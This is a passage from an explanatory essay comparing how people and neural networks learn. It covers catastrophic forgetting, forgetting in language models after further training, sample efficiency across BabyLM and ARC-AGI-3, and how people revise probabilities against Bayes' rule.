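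When the networks returned to task A, those in the 30° condition used rule B for the old plants almost every time, while those in the 180° condition went straight back to rule A. People again showed the same ordering, with an estimated probability of using rule B about 0.2 higher in the 30° group than in the 180° group. The difference appeared in both an initial sample and a replication.

People can also overwrite old learning, particularly when the new task resembles the old one, but they did so much less completely than the networks. Of the 80 people analysed in the 30° group, 38 answered with rule B at the retest and 42 with rule A. The analysis excluded 21 others who never adopted rule B during task B. Including them lowers the share who overwrote the old rule from 47.5% to about 38%.

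The comparison is also uneven because each network went through its twin's trials 100 times in each phase, as networks need more training to reach stable performance. More training on task B gives more chance to overwrite task A, so the difference between partial and nearly complete interference may be partly due to the length of training. The networks were also very simple, with only linear units, although the main effects held in a nonlinear version.

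### Why similar tasks do more damage

The mechanism in the networks is simple enough to work through by hand. Each plant produces a pattern of activity in the middle layer. During task B, the weights from the old plants to the middle layer can't change, because those inputs are switched off. The damage has to come through the output weights, which all the plants share. When one gradient step changes these weights to correct a new plant's answer, it also changes an old plant's answer by

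α × (error on the new plant) × (overlap)

where α is the learning rate. To get the overlap, multiply the two plants' activity in each middle unit and add up the results.

Suppose a network has two middle units. An old plant has the pattern (1, 0), a new one has (0.8, 0.6), and their overlap is 0.8. With output weights of (1, 0), the network's answer is 1 for the old plant, which is correct, and 0.8 for the new one, which should be 0. Training on the new plant until its error disappears moves the weights to (0.36, −0.48), which lowers the answer for the old plant from 1 to 0.36. If the new plant's pattern had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero, and no amount of training on it would have changed the answer for the old plant.

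Holton and colleagues found that when the rules were the same or 30° apart, their networks' patterns for the new plants lay in the same two-dimensional plane as those for the old ones. When the rules were 180° apart, the new patterns lay in a second plane at right angles to the first, where the overlap is zero. The flat stretch in learning was probably the time the networks took to build that second plane. The old plane doesn't work for an opposite rule because summer feedback pushes a new plant's pattern one way and winter feedback pushes it equally hard the other way. With a 30° difference, the two pushes are mostly in the same direction.

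Nobody recorded the participants' brains, so this explanation is only a prediction for people. In a related study, *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 54 people as they learned two tasks in alternation. Participants predicted whether a seed would grow, in one task from the amounts of sun and water and in the other from its position on a map. People did worse in training when both tasks had the same underlying structure (60% correct, against 67% when the structures differed), although the researchers had expected them to do better. In the same-structure group, the brain's responses to the two tasks were similar at first but became more distinct with practice, and the difference in accuracy shrank. This suggests that sharing representations between tasks can worsen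 performance in brains as well, although the experiment alternated the tasks and so did not measure forgetting.

### Lumpers and splitters

Holton and colleagues divided the 30° group into "lumpers", who answered with rule B when the old plants returned, and "splitters", who went back to rule A. The names come from a letter in which Charles Darwin said it was good to have both "hair-splitters" and "lumpers" among the naturalists who classify species. Lumpers and splitters also differed on measures not used to sort them.

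| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Networks with small initial weights | Networks with large initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy at the start of task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recalling which half of the study a plant came from | 75.5% | 90.2% | not tested | not tested |

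Lumpers were better at using the rule, while splitters were better at remembering individual plants. Splitters' weaker transfer was not simply due to a lack of effort, because they did better on the summer locations, which people had to memorise.

Networks also divided in a similar way according to the size of their initial weights. A network that starts with very small weights has to build its patterns from the task, and they end up reflecting the rule. A network that starts with large random weights already has a distinct pattern for every plant, so it can learn the task mainly by adjusting its outputs. Networks with large initial weights overwrote the old rule only about 20% of the time.

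The match is neat but loose. Holton and colleagues acknowledge that brains have no direct counterpart to the scale of a network's initial weights. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) reused the plant task with another kind of network in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*. They point out that changing this scale also changes training in other ways. It is also unclear whether a lumper in one 35-minute session would be a lumper in another task.

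### Practising one task at a time

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found a much sharper contrast between people and networks. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), about 200 people played a gardening game. On each trial, a participant saw one of two gardens and then a tree, and decided whether to plant it there. Participants had to learn by trial and error that success depended on how leafy the tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other.

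Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden. One group finished all the trials in one garden before moving to the other, a second switched at random, a third switched every 20 trials, and a fourth switched every 2. Everyone then took a test that mixed the gardens and gave no feedback. The group that had practised one garden at a time did best overall. It beat the random group even on test trials where the garden had just changed, although its training had included only one such change. People who had trained on the random mixture were more likely to use a single compromise rule for both gardens.

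An image-recognition network showed the opposite pattern. It quickly reached top accuracy when it trained on the tasks mixed together, but when it trained on one garden at a time, its accuracy on the other fell to chance after every switch.

Training in blocks does not always help people. When each garden's rule depended on a combination of leafiness and branches that was hard to put into words, the groups scored about the same. Flesch and colleagues also cite studies in sport, translation and mathematics in which mixed practice worked better. But *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* describes an advantage for blocks in a very different task, in which people read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next.

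Holton and colleagues gave everyone the tasks in blocks and varied how similar the rules were, while Flesch and colleagues kept the rules unrelated and varied the order of practice. In the gardening game, a picture on every trial showed which rule applied. In the plant task, only the new plants marked the change, and a shift of 30° could easily look like a correction to the old rule. People seem to keep two rules apart when the rules are clearly different or something signals which one applies, and to merge them more often when the rules are close, so the human results don't conflict. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most.

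The network results look harder to reconcile, because one network forgot an unrelated rule and the other kept an opposite one. The difference probably comes from their inputs. Every plant had its own input unit, so the network could easily give new plants separate patterns. The two gardens contained the same kinds of trees, so their patterns overlapped unless the network used the garden picture to separate them. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, showed that an ordinary network fails to do this because the garden picture never changes during a long block and the network can solve the task without it.

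Their own model adds two mechanisms. The units that signal the task carry over some activity from earlier trials, which causes confusion only when tasks alternate. An extra step, called Hebbian learning, strengthens connections between units that are active together, which ties each task's cue to the middle units that handle the relevant feature. With both additions, the network retained two tasks learned in blocks and did worse after mixed training, as people do. The researchers designed the model to reproduce these human results, so it shows that these mechanisms could work but not that the brain uses them.

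The 2018 comparison was also unequal because only the people had seen trees before. Letting the network learn how trees vary before it saw any gardens reduced its forgetting but did not eliminate it. The people who arranged the trees by leafiness and branches before training gained more from practising one garden at a time.

### Complementary learning systems and replay

The best-known account of how people avoid catastrophic forgetting is the theory of complementary learning systems. According to this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual experiences quickly, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its stored experiences, a process called replay, so the cortex receives old examples mixed with new ones.

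The two-unit example shows why mixing helps. Output weights of (1, −1.33) give the right answer for both plants, 1 for the old one and 0 for the new one. Training on the new plant alone stops at (0.36, −0.48), because nothing corrects the growing error on the old plant. If the old plant returns on every other step, correcting both errors moves the weights towards (1, −1.33). Replay cannot help if both tasks produce exactly the same pattern but need different answers. In that case, the network needs a cue to tell the tasks apart.

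Engineers use replay too. A system that learns video games, for instance, can store past moments of play and train on them again alongside new ones. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. This loosely resembles the way some of the brain's connections become harder to change.

Holton and colleagues tried both methods in their networks, and neither reproduced the splitters, who avoided interference but generalised poorly. This is weak evidence against replay in people, because replay may need more time than the experiment allowed. The gardening result is harder to explain, because people did worse when old and new examples arrived already mixed, even though mixing is supposed to protect memory. One possible explanation, from the 2023 model, is that rapid switching itself impairs performance.

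### Further training of language models

Language models have the same problem whenever developers train them further. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which here came from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model learned from its own answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team trained models on one task at a time, then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

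| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain on task | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on task | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
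| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then reached lower accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

The difference seems to come from whether the model trains on its own answers or someone else's. If a model asked for an even number usually answers 2 or 4 and sometimes 7, reinforcement learning makes 7 less likely and changes little else. Fine-tuning on an example answer of 38 would instead push the model towards an answer it hardly ever gave. Chen and colleagues tested other explanations by removing parts of the reinforcement learning method, including a penalty for drifting from the original model, and forgetting stayed low in nearly every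 case. Fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Generating answers only once, before training, was not enough.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion and proposed a law that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's probabilities on the new task from their original values, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. In the image network, they could calculate which correct labels would move the probabilities least. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the reward itself does not protect old abilities.

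The law may not be general, since it did not always hold in experiments by Chen and colleagues. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for an explanation inside a model with 3 billion weights. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's internal circuits than fine-tuning did, but it learned the new task more slowly. This resembles the trade-off in the plant experiment, where the networks that kept the old rule took longer to learn the new one.

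Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that prolonged pretraining can increase later forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) builds on this finding. Its explanation is that after long training, small changes to the weights have large effects, so the model learns new things and loses old ones more readily.

Forgetting looks milder in models that developers have released. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method, comparing each model's answers to the same questions before and after a stage of training. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong and corrected for guessing, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will go from right to wrong on a quarter of them by chance. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate,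 though it was often worse for questions about culture and factual knowledge. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had similar effects when used to train step-by-step reasoning.

Chen and colleagues trained models on one narrow task at a time, much like a long block in the gardening game, while commercial training usually mixes many kinds of data. This probably explains much of the difference. The severe losses therefore show that fine-tuning can cause heavy forgetting, but not that it usually does so in a finished product. The study also used models with at most 8 billion weights, so it doesn't show how much the largest systems forget.

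A wrong answer after training doesn't always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that could answer a question about a US president and then add computer code, which made the answer hard to extract. Chen and colleagues cite other work in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored lost abilities. When training does threaten an ability, developers can use replay even without the original training data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a method in which the model generates its own rehearsal examples before the new training begins.

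### Learning after release

In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues described released models as largely static, and what a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends. Software can make a lesson last by saving it as a text note, such as one about a user's preferences or a mistake in an earlier job, and inserting the note into the input of later conversations. A new note doesn't overwrite what is in the model's weights, and notes about two similar tasks can be kept separately. But a note helps only if the software retrieves it when it is relevant and the model follows it. In terms of complementary learning systems, the notes are a fast store without the slow learning that would turn many separate episodes into a general skill.

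The alternative is to update the weights. Developers can collect feedback from use and occasionally train a new version on it, so learning happens in batches and every user gets the same version. A system that updated itself continuously would learn one task after another, which is when networks forget most. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a system could learn more safely from its own outputs than from internet text or the experience of other systems. Their evidence comes from short training runs on single tasks, so the idea is reasonable but still untested for systems that learn for months.

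## How much experience a person and a model need

In the plant experiment, each network had to go through the trials of the person it was matched with 100 times before its performance settled. Differences like this lie behind the common claim that people learn far more than machines do from each piece of feedback. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how well a learner performs after a given amount of experience. Whether people have the advantage depends a lot on when one starts counting each learner's experience.

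### Words heard and words read

Experience is easiest to count for language, because children and language models both learn from words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, and that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Spread over the first 13 years of life, 100 million words is about 21,000 a day, or roughly two hours and twenty minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. This seems plausible for a talkative household, and many children probably hear less.

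For individual models the ratio can be larger still. An English token is about three quarters of a word on average, so the 15 trillion training tokens of Llama 3, a model from 2024, come to about 11 trillion words:

11,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 110,000

A person talking without a break would need about 140,000 years to say that much. If the child heard only 30 million words, the ratio would rise to about 370,000. Developers of the newest models rarely publish token counts, so the ratio for a current model is uncertain.

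This calculation shows how much text developers used, which may be much more than a model needs to learn English. Llama 3's training text also included computer code, encyclopaedia articles and dozens of other languages, which is far more than a 13-year-old is expected to know. Researchers have to train a network on only as many words as a child encounters to find out what it can learn from them.

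### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a competition that started in 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) describes its two main tracks, in which teams train a model on fewer than 10 million words or fewer than 100 million. The organisers want better training methods, and they also hope that experiments on models trained on more childlike data will be more informative about people.

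*BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that just 39% of the text in the first edition's collections was developmentally plausible, meaning the kind of language a child might encounter. Models also reread their text, whereas a child hears most sentences once. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that the 2026 rules therefore set a separate limit on the total text a model reads, counting repeats.

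One of the challenge's tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 50%. In the 2025 track for models that learn by interacting, the organisers' baseline model scored 72.16%. A network can therefore learn a fair amount of grammar from a small body of text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes one team's attempt to improve on the baseline with dialogue and reinforcement learning. The team's best model scored only 56.36%. Its models beat the baseline at tracking what happens to objects in a story (36.03 against 28.06), but failed at forming new words from invented ones, a task based on the old test in which a child sees one "wug" and has to name two.

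This team's models were weaker than the other entries in the track, so they are a poor guide to the whole competition. But the wider results were also disappointing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the latest edition, reports that no interactive entry outperformed the models trained on text alone, and no entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. Children learn language by talking to people and looking at things, so we might expect both to help models. Perhaps conversation and vision matter less than they seem to, but it is at least as likely that nobody has found a good way to use them in a small model.

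*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (July 2026) reported results from 18 teams, with a best language-understanding score of 60.99 out of 100. The overall winner and the winners of all three tracks were encoder-only models, which read a whole passage at once and can use the words after a gap to fill it in. Children hear words in order, so the design that did best with limited training data is not the one that most resembles how a child takes in language.

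BabyLM models still have no good equivalent of learning from conversation or from sight, and doing well on a grammar test takes much less than using language as a child does. The models' results weaken the claim that networks need trillions of words to learn language, but they don't show that a network can learn what a child does from 100 million words.

### Sutskever's argument

Some researchers think people and models differ in more than the amount of data they need. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He called this "very fundamental". He asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for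 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career.

Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model does well on hard tests but makes strange mistakes in ordinary work. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model brings back the first bug.

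Sutskever's main human example is learning to drive. Crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the point, he says a teenager is ready after about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel. He attributes this to a value function, which he suspects emotions help to provide. Teenagers can sense how badly they are driving as soon as they start, so they can correct themselves. Emotions are fairly simple, and he thinks that is why they remain useful in a world so different from the one they evolved in, though hunger is a poor guide where food is plentiful.

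Sutskever also said that a learner without a value function can do everything that a learner with one can, only more slowly. So emotions might explain part of the teenager's speed, but by his account they don't explain why people generalise better.

The obvious reply is that the teenager didn't start from nothing. A 17-year-old has spent about 100,000 waking hours seeing and moving around, many of them as a passenger or a pedestrian, and has inherited a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. There is usually an instructor in the next seat as well. The ten hours are the cost of the last step. (They are also optimistic, since many learners need several times as long to pass a test.)

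Sutskever raised much of this himself. He agreed that evolution has probably given people a lot of help with vision and movement. He thought years of visual experience explained less, because a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety, yet he believes he could recognise cars well enough to drive at that age. He also argued that evolution can't explain why people learn mathematics and programming well, because both are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people might "have just better machine learning, period". His claim is about how well people and models learn, and he accepts that models already outperform the average person at language, mathematics and coding.

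The argument from mathematics is better than the one from driving, but it isn't decisive. People invented algebra and programming languages and kept the versions that other people could learn, so it is less surprising that these subjects suit human minds. Evolution could also have given people general abilities, such as working memory and a readiness to imitate, that help with almost any subject. Sutskever might count those abilities as the better machine learning he has in mind. In that case the disagreement is about how specific the inherited abilities are, and how quickly teenagers learn to drive can't settle it.

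### Learning from nine examples

The other reply to Sutskever is that a pretrained model can learn in context, from a few examples in its input, and that this looks much more like the teenager's ten hours than pretraining does. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tested this in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, using a task from an earlier experiment with people.

In that experiment, people learned by trial and error where coloured animals belonged on a grid. The colour set the horizontal position and the animal set the vertical one, or the other way round. People practised on only nine of the 25 combinations of five colours and five animals, covering one full row and one full column. Someone who had worked out that blue means column 3 and alligator means row 2 could place a blue alligator without having seen one. When related examples came in blocks, 47 of 58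 people generalised in this way, and when the same examples came in random order, 36 of 60 did.

Russin and colleagues first trained a network on the task from random weights. With shuffled examples, it learned the nine practised combinations but did poorly on the other 16. A network that had already practised on many similar tasks could work out the missing positions from the nine examples in its input, without changing its weights. Two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, could also do this, although they had not been trained specifically on such tasks. Like people, they did better when the examples came in blocks. Both did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates and no short rule was available.

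The smaller networks' match with people is limited evidence, because the researchers chose practice tasks that would produce an advantage for blocks. The language models are better evidence because they acquired the same preference from ordinary text. The conditions were also easier for the models, which received the nine answers in their input, while people had to guess and then remember them.

A few examples are enough for tasks with a simple rule. Nine were enough for most of the people and for models that are now several generations old. Both the people and the models relied on earlier experience, as in the line-sorting task.

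However, the network remembers less when it learns quickly. To imitate a person with a lot on their mind, the researchers made the network ignore each example in its input with a certain probability. The higher the probability, the worse it generalised from a few examples and the longer it took to learn. It also made more errors while learning, and those errors changed its weights more. When the researchers later tested it without examples in the input, it remembered more.

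Earlier experiments found the same working-memory trade-off in people. Their brains showed weaker prediction-error signals when they had only a few things to learn at once. Russin and colleagues ran no new human study, so their network offers an explanation of known results but has not yet predicted new ones.

A model with frozen weights that needs nine examples to do a task today will need the same nine tomorrow, whereas people usually retain some of what they learned. Counting only one day's examples therefore makes the model look more efficient than it is.

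### An unfamiliar game

In the grid task, the experimenter chose the examples. Outside a laboratory, learners often have to find out for themselves what is worth knowing. ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well they do this. The foundation wants to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* traces the term to the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in the 1940s distinguished fluid intelligence from crystallised intelligence, the skills and knowledge already acquired.

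The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design of the games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each has several levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned from earlier ones.

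The score depends on the number of actions. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system took, the score for the level is

(h ÷ a)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Levels that it doesn't finish score zero, and later levels count for more.

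To set the baseline, the foundation recorded 486 members of the public playing 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means only that at least two people completed every level of each game at first sight. The baseline is the median among those who finished the level, so it leaves out the people who got stuck.

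At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading models. This low score looked like strong evidence for Sutskever's view, but within about six months OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored far higher. The size of the improvement depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the same semi-private set of games.

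| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between moves | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model's hidden reasoning, condensed when it gets long |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Astra's lowest score at any reasoning setting | 17.5% | 96.7% |
| Cost of the best run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so it is the right one for comparing them. On this harness, Astra scored 62.7% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compare Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on the other harness.

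The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features had already raised Sol's scores substantially, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates. Under the Standard harness, a model is like a player who forgets everything after each move except some written notes. People don't play like that, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to human play, though people can't store their reasoning word for word.

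With the Provider Adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games. If experience is measured by the number of actions taken in an unfamiliar game, the claim that people learn more from each piece of feedback is now false for these games. However, the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

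The early failures may also have had less to do with learning than they seemed to. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games without the pictures. People no longer needed fewer steps than models on these games, which suggests that models had trouble with the visual layout, although some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature and the copies could not be exact. *ARC-AGI-3* argues against that explanation. Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game, but 97.1% with a harness built by a team at Duke University, so it could evidently read the grid. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The harness let the model run code on its record of earlier moves and may also have helped it with the layout, so these results don't rule out a problem with perception.

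### What a fair count would include

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that internal computation is not counted, so a model can reason at any length before it moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while participants earned about $13 per game attempted and had a soft limit of 20 minutes for each. A person who had hours to think before each move would probably need fewer moves too.

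The number of actions also doesn't measure what each player knew before the game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, and found that they drew on prior knowledge. Models may have had more specific preparation. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on similar puzzles inflated scores on its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code correctly even though the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones to reduce this risk, but outsiders can't check how many similar games a company has used in training.

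A fair count would need entries like these on both sides:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Inherited abilities and a lifetime of seeing, acting, talking and being taught | The choice of design, all training text including repeats, every attempt in reinforcement learning, and practice on similar tasks |
| During the task | Examples, actions and corrections from others | Examples, actions, corrections and anything the harness carries forward |
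| Thinking | Time spent on the problem, and replay afterwards | All the reasoning generated between actions |
| After the task | What the person can still do a week later | What the model can still do in a new conversation |

A fair comparison also requires both learners to reach the same level at the same task. A model trained on 11 trillion words has learned far more than a child, so part of the 110,000 to 1 ratio comes from material that the child hasn't learned.

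A company that wants to know how quickly a system can learn a new job needs to count experience from the start of the task and test what the system retains later. By this measure, people no longer have a general advantage in learning the task, but they retain more than a model with frozen weights and no saved notes. Finding out whether brains have a better learning method requires counting all experience, from birth for a person or from random weights for a model. Children still seem far more efficient by that measure, at least when experience is counted in words. Nobody can say how much more efficient they are overall, because there is no agreed way to convert an hour of watching a parent cook into an amount of text.

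## Revising a probability when new evidence or advice arrives

Bayes' rule, which appeared earlier as a way to reverse a probability, also gives the exact amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief about a fact. It therefore provides a standard for judging whether a learner draws the right amount from each example. Counting examples doesn't measure this, and the delta rule can't settle it because it leaves the learning rate open. Psychologists were comparing people with the Bayesian standard by the 1960s, and researchers now do the same with language models.

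### Bayes' rule and the bag task

The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 75% means odds of 3.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the person's probability unchanged.

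The classic experiment uses two bags of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

A red chip is 7/3 times as probable if the bag is the mostly red one, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. The odds start at 1, so they become

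(7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

This is a probability of about 97%. Most people say something between 70% and 80%.

The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Four red chips in four draws would be equally strong evidence, and so would 104 red and 100 blue, although that last sample looks almost evenly mixed.

Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, describes people as conservative. Their opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the Bayesian amount, but people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation warrants. If they needed two, the odds in the bag task would be (7/3)², and the answer would be 84%. If they needed three, the answer would be 76%, and if they needed five, 66%. Typical answers therefore fit a person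 who needs about three chips for each one that should be enough.

Edwards thought the main cause of conservatism was that people know what each chip means but can't put the meanings together. An earlier study, *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), fits this explanation a little awkwardly. It found that conservatism stayed the same as the number of draws grew, although more draws should give people more to combine. Conservatism shrank when each draw was less informative.

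Conservatism may also be a habit that works well outside the laboratory. The bag task guarantees exact proportions and independent draws. But if eight friends praise a restaurant, some of them may have read the same review, which would make their praise weaker evidence than eight independent opinions.

### Weak and strong evidence

In 2019 the economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed this literature and concluded that underinference, or revising a probability too little, was by far the dominant bias. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that the review lists over 500 experimental conditions with this kind of two-way signal, but none with a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

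They therefore ran a version with weaker signals. A computer chose a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and 500 people saw the suit of one card before giving the chance of each deck. The card's accuracy ranged from barely better than a coin toss to about 95%. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average person behaved as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. This formula implies the following answers:

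| Correct answer | Answer from the fitted formula | Weight on the evidence (1 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 68.5% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

People who started at 50% and saw a single strong card had nothing to combine, yet they still moved too little. Poor combination therefore can't fully explain conservatism, though it probably contributes. When people in the same study saw three cards at once, they gave too little weight to the number of cards.

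Augenblick and colleagues propose that people have an imprecise sense of how strong a signal is, so they adjust their estimate towards the strength of a typical signal. This makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker. In support of this, people who scored lower on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions, and errors shrank with practice. The errors also affected purchases, as people bought too many cards that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence.

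The same pattern appears where people have more money at stake. Nobody knows the correct probability of a football result, but prices can be tested without it because a Bayesian's squared changes in probability must equal, on average, the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). A move from 50% to 70% has a squared change of 0.04 and reduces uncertainty by the same amount. Moving from 50% to 60% and back again produces squared changes totalling 0.02 but no overall fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to more than 5 million transactions in a sports-betting market and 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the day's news was weak evidence about it. Close to the outcome, they tended to move too little. Option prices also reflect how much traders dislike risk, so they measure belief less cleanly than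 the answers about cards.

People can also overreact because they neglect the prior. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe a formula from the economist David Grether that keeps the two errors apart:

odds after = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

In Bayes' rule, both exponents equal 1. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a disease, and that a positive test is nine times as probable in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't. The correct probability of disease after a positive test is about 8%, but a person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.7 would estimate 32%. This person underweights the test result (β < 1), but the estimate is still far too high because they also underweight the rarity of the disease (α < 1).

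When evidence arrives gradually, Bayes' rule and the delta rule can give the same result. Suppose someone thinks an AI assistant is right 80% of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had seen ten answers, eight of them right. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer should lower the estimate to 8/11, or 73%. The delta rule gives the same estimate with a learning rate of 1/11, and this rate falls with each new answer.

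*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people, who used a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Participants' estimates of the assistant's accuracy moved in the right direction, but at about half the Bayesian rate. At that rate, the estimate in the example would be 76% instead of 73%. The Bayesian rate depends on how firmly a person held their initial estimate, which is harder to know than the contents of a bag.

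People also carried their estimates over from one task to the next. An extra 10 points at the end of one task raised the starting estimate for the next by 3 to 4 points. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, but if the same system does both tasks, its success at one is probably some evidence about how it will do at the other.

### Good news and bad news

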